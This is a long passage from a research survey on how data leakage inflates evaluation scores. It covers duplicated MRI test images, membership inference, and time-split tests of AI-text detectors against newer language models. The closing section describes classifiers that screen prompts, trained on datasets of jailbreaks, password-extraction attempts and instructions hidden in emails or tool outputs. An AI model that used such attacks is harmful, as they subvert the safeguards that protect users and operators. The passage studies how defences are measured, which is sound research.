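How much a repeated test item raises a score depends partly on how often it appeared in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a competition mathematics test. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but around 100 copies brought it close to the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Fewer copies may be enough to raise a classifier's score, because a classifier only has to produce a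 label, while those models had to reproduce whole solutions. In a question-answering experiment reanalysed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, one copy raised accuracy by about 1 point and 16 copies raised it by about 21 points.

### The brain-tumour audit

Retraining a model without the leakage gives a better estimate than rescoring a finished one. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) did this with brain-scan classifiers in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, which found that adding a simulated quantum circuit did not improve them. They used a public collection of 7,200 MRI images, including 1,600 for testing, each labelled with one of three tumour types or no tumour. The collection's curator had said the current version contained no duplicates.

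Duong and colleagues reduced each image to a 64-bit code, called a perceptual hash, that changes little when someone resizes or re-saves the image. Two images counted as copies if their codes were nearly the same and their thumbnails matched closely. This search found copies of 757 test images in the training set. But mirroring a scan changes its code. When the researchers compared the images in all eight rotations and reflections, the count rose to 1,269, or 79% of the test set.

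Many of the scans came from an older collection that identified the patients. Of the 917 test images from that collection, 915 showed a patient who was also in the training set. Only 87 of the 1,600 test images had no copy in the training set and showed no patient known to be in it.

Duong and colleagues then pooled the images, split them in two ways, and trained the same models on each split. One split kept together only the copies found in the first search. The stricter split kept together all the copies they had found and all images of the same known patient. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost under the stricter split, with gains shown as negative numbers.

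| Test images | Only the final layers trained | Whole pretrained network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3 to 7.8 | 3.3 to 3.6 |
| With a copy in training | 3.9 to 9.6 | 3.7 to 4.0 |
| Sharing only a patient with training | 2.3 to 6.9 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| With no detected link | −5.5 to 3.5 (mean −0.4) | −1.7 to 1.2 |

Accuracy on the unlinked images hardly changed on average, so the stricter split didn't simply make the task harder. The fine-tuned networks lost about as much accuracy on images linked only by patient as on images with a copy, so removing every copy would have left much of the leakage.

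In an earlier version of the paper, the team estimated the effect of leakage at less than 0.5 points by comparing accuracy on leaked test images with accuracy on 832 images they believed were clean. The better search showed that at most 87 of those 832 were clean, so most of the comparison group had leaked as well.

The two groups also came from different sources, which could have distorted the estimate in either direction. The fine-tuned models were only 30% to 37% accurate on the 87 clean images, compared with at least 98% on images with a copy. Leakage explains little of this gap. Distribution shift is the likelier cause, because 74 of the 87 images show gliomas from a collection that supplied none of the gliomas in the training set. Oblakov and colleagues' rescoring also compares overlapping and apparently clean items within one test set, so it could be wrong for the same reasons.

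### Testing whether an item is familiar

Membership inference uses a model's output to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version takes the logarithm of the text's perplexity, and an unusually low value suggests that the model was trained on the text. Since repetitive text also gets low values, one variant divides by the size of the text after compression, and another subtracts the value that a second, similar model gives the same text. All these versions need the model's word probabilities, which a company selling a detector has no reason to provide.

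In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five membership inference methods on models trained on the Pile. Because the Pile is a public collection of text, they knew which texts the models had seen. The AUC was below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code.

Duan and colleagues showed how dates could have produced the better results reported in earlier studies. For their largest model, the best AUC on Wikipedia articles was 0.58 when the seen and unseen articles came from the same period. When they kept the seen articles, which dated from before March 2020, but replaced the unseen ones with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC rose to 0.80. The newer articles covered new topics in new words, so the method was partly detecting their age. An auditor who compares a detector's behaviour on essays from 2019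 and 2026 can likewise mistake the effect of age for evidence that the detector has seen the older essays.

The methods are also easy to defeat. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single word or word fragment in a training text with a random one, the method that used a second model flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts as seen. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 10% of new texts.

Newer methods haven't solved the problem. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, a language model with public training data. They matched the seen and unseen texts on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, then confirmed that a word-counting program couldn't tell them apart. The best AUC was 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the texts, some methods' AUCs shifted by up to 0.42. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks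 on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a more powerful method that requires training many comparison models and still found AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) reports that pooling evidence from many documents works better than testing each one separately. This suits benchmarks, since a tester usually wants to know whether a developer trained on the whole collection, not on one essay. But the tester still needs comparable texts that the model can't have seen.

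On a benchmark for AI-text detectors, membership inference would tend to mark the AI texts as seen and the human texts as unseen. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) measured an AUC of 0.66 for telling a model's training texts from unseen human ones. When they replaced the unseen texts with AI-written ones, the AUC fell to 0.20. Machine-written text, like training data, tends to have low perplexity, so the method usually mistook it for training data. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, proved that detecting machine text and inferring membership have the same optimal statistic, given enough data. A tester would therefore have to compare human texts only with other human texts, and AI texts only with others from the same generator.

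All of these studies tested general language models. Fine-tuned classifiers may be easier to test, because developers often train them on the same labelled examples several times, and Duan and colleagues found that membership inference worked better after repeated passes over the training data. But if a commercial detector returns only a score, and that score is close to 0 for nearly every human essay, a tester has little basis for telling which essays were in its training data.

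### Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

Date comparisons need only scores, dated test items and a reliable training cutoff, so outsiders can try them on a commercial product. Testers often take lower accuracy on items dated after the cutoff as a sign that the model had seen the older items.

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed that this drop can depend on how the questions are written. They had a language model write 1,643 questions from dated mathematics and physics papers, then tested eight models on them. Accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the cutoff. But on fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the abstracts of some of the same papers, three models did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse after the cutoff. Rewriting the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, also removed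 a drop that earlier researchers had reported.

To test whether the rewriting hid exposure, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's response to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. They conclude that the lack of a drop doesn't prove there was no contamination. The lack of a drop might still mean that contamination did little to raise the score, since a multi-step problem is harder to answer from a partly memorized abstract.

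*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* describes the opposite error, in which a drop in performance looks like evidence of leakage but isn't. Four of five leading models did significantly better on older forecasting questions than on newer ones, even though every event happened after the models' cutoffs, so none of them could have memorised an answer. A model's training data gives it more information about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later, and this alone can produce the drop. The observed error on older questions is the error the model would have made without leakage, minus the effect of leakage. An observed error of 0.15 could be 0.15 with no leakage, or 0.25 that leakage reduced by 0.10. The paper proves that adding more questions cannot settle which is right without outside information.

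A known cutoff is one source of such information, because leakage should stop there abruptly. Another is a control model that can't have seen any of the answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answers 80% of the questions from before its cutoff correctly and 70% of the later ones, while the control scores 72% and 68%. The control's 4-point drop suggests that the newer questions are harder. The model dropped 10 points, so the other 6 are the estimated inflation, and its adjusted score on the older questions is 74%. This works only if both models' scores would have dropped equally without leakage. In one of the paper's tests, a control model that was too weak made leakage appear larger.

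The researchers checked their estimators by planting leakage. They trained two copies of a language model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how the events turned out. The estimator detected the leakage but roughly doubled its size. The estimated jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052, measured as a reduction in squared error, whereas the true average inflation was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", and learning this made the leaked model worse on later questions, which enlarged the estimated jump.

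Partial memory can also have a large effect. If a model without leaked information gives an event a 40% chance and the event happens, the squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

As a positive control, the researchers applied the cutoff method to LiveCodeBench, where others had already documented contamination. Relative to models with 2025 cutoffs, GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on problems from just before its October 2023 cutoff than on problems from just after it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant gap at the other dates tested. The researchers didn't use these gaps to adjust scores for all the older problems, because the data didn't support the extra assumption this requires.

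On real forecasting questions, only GPT-5.5 showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. Five other models showed no significant leakage at the dates tested, but the tests could have missed smaller effects.

These studies, too, concern general language models. Researchers have run AI-text detectors on writing published after the detectors' release, but distribution shift could also lower the scores. An older version of the same detector could serve as the control, if the vendor still offers it and it performs about as well.

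### Leakage with no shared wording

Some leakage would escape even a perfect search of the training data. Angulo and colleagues sort their five types of exposure by the safeguard that each defeats. The table gives invented examples, for safety classifiers, of the four types other than direct exposure to the test items:

| Type | Source of the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | The material behind the test item | Private test messages are modelled on published accounts of scams that were in the training data |
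| Temporal | A later outcome | A misinformation classifier tested on posts from 2025 has learned from 2026 news which rumours were false |
| Distributional | A familiar pattern | New harmful requests use a role-play template that is common in the training data |
| Acquired | The test run itself | A guard model with web access finds the benchmark's labels online |

The chatbot phrases that Dingfelder and Riess found in DetectRL resemble the distributional type. For this type, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing in advance changes that preserve what the test is meant to measure, then reporting scores on both the original and the changed items. With a safety classifier, a tester could keep the harmful request and replace the role-play story around it. With an AI-text detector, the tester can't have a language model reword the human essays, because the essays would no longer be purely human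 writing. Small mechanical changes, such as different line breaks, are safer.

### When the training data is private

A vendor can search its own data and publish the results without releasing the data, as Oblakov and colleagues did. An independent tester could also send the vendor coded versions of the word runs in a private test set. The vendor would code its training texts the same way and report the matches, so neither side would have to hand over its full texts. This would find only exact matches, and the tester would have to trust the vendor to search all its training texts.

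Angulo and colleagues propose that whoever publishes a score should mark each of five types of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. A publisher who marks "unknown" should give the reason: nobody could check, nobody did check, or the information is confidential. Of the 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations they examined, only 5% fully reported how the evaluators had dealt with direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. If a vendor discloses neither its detector's training data nor the results of a search for overlap, an outside tester who uses a public benchmark should mark direct contamination as "unknown", even if a membership test found nothing.

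## Time-split experiments: AI-text detectors facing newer language models

A detector can't have trained on text from a language model that didn't exist yet, so researchers can split AI text by the generator's release date without searching for overlap. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, did this with 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026.

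### The same abstracts, rewritten 23 times

Nakajima and Mizuno collected 34,925 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018 and sampled 4,000 of them, equally from four broad fields. Each model version rewrote all 4,000 by condensing each abstract into bullet points and then expanding the points into a new abstract. Because every rewrite describes research from that period, its subject matter can't reveal that a machine wrote it.

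The design also avoids several faults that audits have found in benchmarks. Each abstract stayed on the same side of the split as all its rewrites, with 3,164 papers for training and 791 for testing. The researchers repeated everything with ten random splits. They deleted chat phrases such as "Here is a rewritten version:" from 349 rewrites. They also converted both classes to the same plain typography, because publishers' databases had already replaced the curved quotation marks and long dashes in the human abstracts. This step changed 46% of the rewrites. Without it, a detector could have learned to tell the classes apart by punctuation, as some detectors did by the line breaks in arXiv abstracts.

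Each detector was a copy of RoBERTa trained on the 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each, so all of them had the same amount of training data. The 30,925 abstracts that no model had rewritten served only to set the thresholds, so that each detector would flag 1% of human abstracts. (For most experiments a random 5,000 of them were enough.)

The detectors differed only in which versions supplied the rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno compared four schedules, which correspond to different ways of maintaining a detector:

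| Schedule | Rewrites used for training | Share of the tested version's rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | From the tested version | Median 99.9% |
| Past and current versions | From the tested version and all earlier ones by the same company | Median 99.3% |
| Past versions only | From the company's earlier versions | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions; 26.6% for GPT-5; 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
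| Frozen | From the company's first version in the study | Varies widely: 86% for Qwen3.8, at most 0.6% for GPT-5 and every later OpenAI version |

Muse-Glimmer, released in August 2026, is the first open model in the Muse family, Meta's successor to Llama. The third row covers 20 versions because each company's first version has no predecessor.

A conventional benchmark test resembles the first two rows. If a developer had collected rewrites from every OpenAI version up to and including GPT-5 and split them at random by paper, the detector would have caught nearly all the GPT-5 rewrites in the test set. But that detector could not have existed on the day GPT-5 was released, because its training data included GPT-5 rewrites. The best detector available that day, trained on rewrites from all earlier OpenAI versions, would have caught 26.6%. The test rewrites, papers, training recipe and amount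 of data are the same in both cases, so the difference of 73 percentage points comes entirely from including GPT-5 rewrites in training. A random split accurately measures performance on versions included in training, but not on a new version released since the detector was last trained.

For most releases, it hides a much smaller drop. Among the 18 versions without a collapse, the median detection rate with past versions only was 95.4%. That still means missing almost 5% of rewrites instead of about 0.1%, but a journal could tolerate that.

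The result of a single time split depends heavily on the cutoff date. A cutoff just before GPT-4.1, in April 2025, would have given a detection rate of at least 85%, compared with 26.6% for one just before GPT-5, four months later.

### How robust the two collapses are

Nakajima and Mizuno also tried a simpler detector that only compares how often words occur in human and AI sentences. When trained only on past versions, it caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, so the collapses aren't limited to RoBERTa. They then tested two other prompts on 500 abstracts. With the one that just asked the model to improve the text's clarity and coherence, detection fell from 95.1% to 7.9% for GPT-5 and from 75.3% to 7.1% for Muse-Glimmer.

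Changing the threshold had more effect. When the researchers allowed the detectors to flag 5% of human abstracts instead of 1%, detection using only past versions rose to 57.9% for GPT-5 but just 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer. Many GPT-5 rewrites must have scored slightly too low to be flagged before, while most Muse-Glimmer rewrites had scores typical of human text.

The 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer is a worst case, though, because that detector had trained on only three earlier models, all versions of Llama. A commercial developer would use text from many companies' models. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on all 22 earlier versions from the three companies, it caught 42.5% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A broader mix didn't help with GPT-5. A detector trained on the 11 earlier versions from any of the companies caught 26.7%, practically the same as one trained on OpenAI's alone.

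### Measuring how far a new model's vocabulary has moved

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that a detector trained on one version of a language model also works on another when both versions favour the same words. Language models differ in writing style. In a sample of 40 abstracts, GPT-5 added long dashes to 13 and Llama 4 Maverick added them to none. Llama used "we" less often than the original in 28 abstracts, and GPT-5 did so in 7.

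To put a number on such differences, they counted how often each word occurs in all of a version's rewrites and compared the resulting frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the word frequencies of two versions, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(w) log₂(P(w) / M(w)),

with the sum running over all words w.

Suppose two models use only the words "show" and "reveal". The first uses "show" 75% of the time and "reveal" 25%, and the second does the reverse, so M is 50% for each word. Then D(P‖M) = 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), which is about 0.19. D(Q‖M) is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is also about 0.19. It would be 0 if the two models used the words in the same proportions, and 1 if one used only "show" and the other only "reveal".

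The 23 versions form 253 pairs. For each pair, the researchers averaged the detection rates from training on one version and testing on the other, in both directions. The rank correlation between this average and the vocabulary divergence was −0.85, so detection tended to be worse when the vocabularies were further apart. The correlation was still −0.79 after they adjusted for the time between releases, so that time doesn't fully explain the relationship. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions furthest in vocabulary from their closest predecessor by the same company.

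A correlation can't show that the words caused the failures. Changing how a model is trained may alter its sentence structure as well as its vocabulary, and a detector could be reacting to either. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) measured 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun frequency, in texts from seven language models. In particular settings, some features correlated strongly with how well detectors generalized, but none did in all of them. This is compatible with Nakajima and Mizuno's result, because the divergence adds up small changes across the whole vocabulary, including many that Xia and colleagues counted separately.

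Nakajima and Mizuno propose using the divergence as an early warning. A journal could have a new model rewrite a few hundred old abstracts, compare the vocabulary with that of earlier models, and retest its detector if the distance is large. This takes little work and needs no new human text. But two collapses are too few to show how large a distance should cause concern. Once the journal has the rewrites, it might as well run its detector on them, which would measure the miss rate directly.

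### Failures on older models

How well a detector trained on one model catches another model's text depends on how much the two models differ, more or less regardless of which came first. A detector trained on rewrites by GPT-5.6, from June 2026, catches almost all of that model's text but at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4, from 2023. Among the 104 pairs of versions that one company released on different dates, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer one's rewrites in 47 cases, and the detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older one's in 41. These results count against the explanation that detectors miss newer models because those models write more like people.

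A detector trained on one company's model can work well on another company's model from the same period. The detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from about the same time. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company.

A time split that tests only newer generators would miss these backward failures. They matter because people still use old models, and because anyone screening published papers will encounter text from all periods. If a vendor retrains its detector mainly on the latest models, the detector could score better on new text but stop recognising AI text from 2023.

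An obvious remedy is to cover every version at once. Nakajima and Mizuno tested three ways of doing so:

| Screen covering all 23 versions | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, with thresholds set jointly | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One detector trained on a mix of all versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |

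The first screen flags an abstract if any one of its 23 detectors does. Each detector wrongly flags about 1% of human abstracts, so if their errors were independent, the screen would wrongly flag 21% (1 − 0.99²³). The actual rate is lower, at one in eight human abstracts, because the detectors make some of the same mistakes.

The single detector missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its training data included some. It did well on most other versions, with a median miss rate of 2.8%. The training data may have included too few of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, since 3,164 rewrites divided among 23 versions is about 138 each. But when trained on all the available rewrites, the detector still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's on average, with a range of 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how the papers were divided. Some detectors trained this way missed most rewrites from the versions in their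 own training data, so the training recipe was unstable. A vendor with a bigger model and more human text might do better.

### A commercial detector on the same rewrites

Nakajima and Mizuno also sent 400 rewrites per model version and 5,000 human abstracts to version 3.3.2 of Pangram's detector. It flagged just one human abstract. The share of rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

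These two extremes fit the time-split explanation. Pangram had months to collect GPT-5's output before releasing version 3.3.2 in May 2026, while Muse-Glimmer came out three months later. But newness doesn't explain most of the misses. The detector missed about 32% of the rewrites overall, even though 18 of the 23 versions were older than the detector, and the miss rate had no significant correlation with the release date. The detector also missed more rewrites in the health sciences (45.2%) than in the social sciences (26.5%).

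The detector's strict threshold probably accounts for many of the misses. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) found that relaxing the threshold of the later Pangram 4 to a false positive rate of 0.1% raised the share of AI-written mathematical proofs it caught from 32% to 66%. The miss rates of RoBERTa and Pangram can't be compared directly, because RoBERTa operated at a false positive rate of 1% and Pangram at 0.02%.

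In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested Pangram's detector on GPT-5.4 when OpenAI released the model on 5 March 2026. The detector labelled only 34% of the arXiv abstracts rewritten by GPT-5.4 as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on text from older models. Detection of GPT-5.4 improved significantly after Pangram released version 3.3.2. The company had probably added GPT-5.4's text to its training data, though the update may have changed other things too. Around the time of the first test, Pangram reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues couldn't explain the discrepancy, but suggest that their texts may have been shorter or unlike those the detector was built for.

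### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

Most of the decline in Nakajima and Mizuno's results occurred at two model releases, which suggests that vendors could not rely on retraining detectors on a fixed timetable and buyers could not discount an old accuracy figure by its age. Other studies mostly agree, though they used different measures.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *EvoBench*, a benchmark covering 29 language model versions from seven families, and tested 14 detectors on it. For each version, they reported the AUC averaged over five kinds of text. The table compares an early and a late version for two of the detectors: Fast-DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities, and RADAR, a trained classifier.

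| Model family | Versions compared | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 and April 2024 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | May and November 2024 | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet | February and October 2024 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku | March and October 2024 | 0.91 → 0.65 | 0.84 → 0.82 |
| Qwen | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.73 |

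Most changes were modest, and detection of the Qwen models improved. The exception was Fast-DetectGPT on Claude Haiku. Its AUC on academic peer reviews and similar text fell from 0.94 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while RADAR's rose from 0.67 to 0.82. The new Haiku wasn't harder to detect in general, so a large drop in AUC depends on the detector as well as the generator.

A rerun of part of the benchmark gave similar results. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on four model families, which did not include Claude Haiku. In 29 of the 32 combinations, the standard deviation of the AUC across a family's versions was below 0.05. The largest, 0.26, was for an old RoBERTa detector on versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

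Yu and colleagues recommend training on the first version of each model family so that developers need to retrain less often. In their test of one trained detector, this raised the AUC by about 0.05 on later versions of GPT-4, and by less than 0.02 on later versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But their benchmark ends before GPT-5, and Nakajima and Mizuno's detector, which was not updated after GPT-4, shows the risk of relying on this advice for too long.

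*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) supports the idea of a break around GPT-5. Hao had seven OpenAI models write 400 essays each on two topics from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test. For each model, Hao trained a detector on how predictable the essays were to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The detectors for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini all worked on one another's essays, with AUCs above 0.8. The detectors for o4-mini and GPT-5 also worked on each other's essays, but neither group's detectors worked well on the other group's essays. A detector trained on all seven models did very well on each.

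Hao's texts, features and type of classifier all differ from Nakajima and Mizuno's, so the break is unlikely to be an accident of either design. It may have come before GPT-5, because OpenAI released o4-mini about four months earlier. Nakajima and Mizuno left out OpenAI's o-series, so their data can't show this. But Hao's experiment was small, with only 100 human essays in the test set.

Some evidence suggests a smaller decline. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested language models as detectors. The F1 of detectors from the middle of three generations fell from about 54% to 49% when they judged text from the newest generation. Their accuracy was only about 62% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

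These results best fit a pattern of small losses with an occasional collapse, but it is unclear how often to expect a collapse. Two collapses in 20 releases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%, even if we treat the releases as independent, which they aren't. Nakajima and Mizuno also included no models from Google or Anthropic. Different detectors can also fail on different releases. When Pudasaini and colleagues tried two detectors on generators that neither had been trained on, the one trained on PAN failed on GPT-5.2 but did well on Gemini, and the one trained on COLING-2025 did the opposite.

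Holding out one generator at random would underestimate how much detectors decline on newer models. Huang and colleagues trained a detector that works on images of the page, leaving out one of 15 models at a time. For the omitted models, the share of AI-written proofs it caught fell by only 6.8 percentage points, from 88.0% to 81.2%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But when o4-mini was omitted, the newer GPT-5.1 stayed in the training data. No detector could have trained on GPT-5.1 when o4-mini came out, so this test also has a temporal leak. It measures how well a detector recognizes text from a model missing from an otherwise familiar set, which is easier than recognizing text from newly released models.

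### Limits of the abstracts experiment

Nakajima and Mizuno's figures come from English text in one journal and mainly from one way of using a language model, which is to compress an abstract to bullet points and expand it again. This replaces most of the author's wording, so the near-perfect scores apply to heavy rewriting. Lighter editing is harder to detect, even when the detector was trained on output from the same model version. With 500 abstracts, the median detection rate for such versions was 97.3% for the two-step rewriting but 75.9% for a prompt that asked only for more clarity and coherence.

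The human abstracts are also old and public, so RoBERTa may have seen some of them in pretraining and learned to treat familiar text as human, a risk that Huang and colleagues see in all trained detectors. The collapses suggest that RoBERTa didn't rely on this much. Rewrites by GPT-4 and GPT-5 were equally new to it, so a detector that flagged anything unfamiliar would have caught both. Pangram's single false flag in 5,000 is more doubtful, because the company may have trained its detector on these abstracts.

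A more serious limit is that the experiment splits only the AI text by time. The human abstracts used for training, testing and setting the threshold all come from 2009 to 2018. The 1% false positive rate therefore holds for people who write like *PNAS* authors of that decade, and the experiment does not show how often the detectors would flag an abstract that someone wrote without AI in 2026.

Because the labels of recent text are uncertain, Ren and colleagues ran their experiment on older text. They pretended that chatbots had spread after 2010, trained detectors on human text from 2010 and AI rewrites of it, and tested them on human-written abstracts from each year up to 2020. The detectors judged single sentences, so their error rates were high from the start. The team's own detector wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010, and this rate rose gradually to 26.6% for 2020. A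 widely used method that estimates the AI-written share of a collection from word frequencies gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was practically zero in both years.

Some of this drift may reflect new subjects more than new ways of writing, since computer science made up a growing share of arXiv's papers over that decade. Either way, a detector trained on old human text would face the same change. Retraining is less likely to fix this slow drift than the collapses at new model releases. A vendor can generate thousands of texts with a new model within hours of its release, but it can't easily get thousands of recent texts that are certain to be human. Larger training sets may help. Ren and colleagues estimated the share of AI text in abstracts from 2023 and 2025, and their small detectors trained on 2020 data gave a much higher figure than Pangram did. Pangram's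 figure was close to that of a method they had designed to adjust for drift.

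## Held-out-source experiments: safety classifiers facing unfamiliar datasets

In a held-out-source test, also known as leave-one-dataset-out, researchers train a classifier on some datasets and test it on another that contributed nothing to the training data. They can use this method for safety classifiers, but not the one Nakajima and Mizuno used for AI-text detectors, because harmful posts and prompts don't come from a series of language models with known release dates. Holding out a dataset prevents several kinds of leakage at once, such as shared authors and shared templates. But it also adds distribution shift, because the unfamiliar dataset may cover other topics or define "harmful" differently.

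### Hate speech on Twitter

By 2018, two published systems had F1 scores of 93% and 94% for recognising hateful tweets. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reran both on the same collection of about 15,000 tweets, labelled sexist, racist or neither. They reproduced the scores, then found in the code that both systems had learned from the test tweets.

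One system's developers balanced the classes by including each hateful tweet three times, then split the data. If 85% of the data goes into training, there is a 98% chance (1 − 0.15²) that a hateful tweet in the test set has at least one of its other two copies in the training set. Arango and colleagues report a 38% overlap, which is the chance that a given tweet has copies on both sides of the split. This figure is lower because most tweets end up with all three copies in training. When Arango and colleagues split the data before copying the tweets, the F1 averaged over the three classes fell from 94.5% to 79.6%. The other system had learned its numerical representation of words from all the labelled tweets, including those in the test set. Restricting that step to the training tweets lowered the F1 from 93.1% to 73.1%.

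The corrected scores still came from a random split of one collection. On 9,000 tweets from a 2019 competition, both systems had an F1 of about 47% and caught only 13% of the hateful tweets. This was partly because two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the original collection, so a classifier could do well by recognising those two people. When Arango and colleagues kept each user's tweets on one side of the split, the F1 was 44% for one system and 35% for the other.

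They also tried to repair the collection by capping the number of tweets per user and adding hateful tweets from elsewhere. On the competition tweets, the F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21% to 53% and 62%. But the share of harmless tweets that the systems flagged also rose, from 4% and 7% to 58% and 67%, so much of the apparent improvement came from flagging more tweets of both kinds.

### Splitting abusive posts by date

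In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) compared random splits with time splits on five collections, including the one Arango and colleagues had criticised. For the time split, they trained on the oldest 70% of posts and tested on the newest 15%. The table gives the F1 of RoBERTa for the English tweets and of BERT, its predecessor, for the other languages.

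| Collection | Period covered | Random split | Time split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets (criticised by Arango and colleagues) | 33 months | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| Italian tweets | 26 months | 74.9% | 65.1% |
| Spanish tweets | 10 months | 73.4% | 72.7% |
| English tweets (another collection) | 10 days | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Chinese posts | 8 years | 77.5% | 76.8% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that longer periods generally bring larger losses, but the Chinese posts are a big exception. The people who collected those posts searched for general terms such as "gender discrimination". The search terms for the first English set included the hashtag of an Australian cooking show, and most of the abusive tweets in the newest part of that set are about the show's contestants, whose names a model trained on the older tweets had never seen. Much of the 17-point loss therefore comes from one television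 programme, so it is a poor estimate of how fast hate speech detectors go out of date.

The programme doesn't fully explain the loss. When Jin and colleagues deleted words tied to particular topics, a related model's loss shrank only from 12.9 to 9.7 points. The time split may also have separated the two prolific users' tweets from the rest, but Jin and colleagues didn't check this. Because they sorted abusive and harmless tweets separately, the two classes in the test set may also come from different months, which would violate the rules from malware research.

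Jin and colleagues also tested a general language model, which they hadn't trained on any of the collections, on the same tweets. Its F1 was 71.5% on the newest tweets and 64.3% on the random sample, probably because the newest tweets contained more swearing. This rules out the idea that the newer tweets were simply harder. If they were easier for RoBERTa too, the 17-point gap understates how much training only on older tweets hurt its performance.

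### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied held-out-source testing to classifiers that screen prompts. The 105,000 prompts come from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. The harmless ones include everyday questions and business emails from the energy company Enron.

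Fomin's classifiers use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, produces 4,096 activations in its last layer at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression learns a weight for each activation and uses the weighted sum to estimate how malicious the prompt is. Fomin first tested these classifiers with random splits, using each fifth of the data in turn as the test set. For the held-out-source test, Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17, then trained 17 classifiers, leaving out a different dataset each time and testing on it.

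| Language model supplying the activations | AUC, random split | AUC, held-out source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the AUCs for the smallest model imply a gap of nearly 17. The chance that the Llama classifier scores a random harmless prompt as more malicious than a random malicious one rises from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets didn't reveal the problem. The Llama classifier's AUC on those was 0.997, because it had trained on other prompts from the same six sources.

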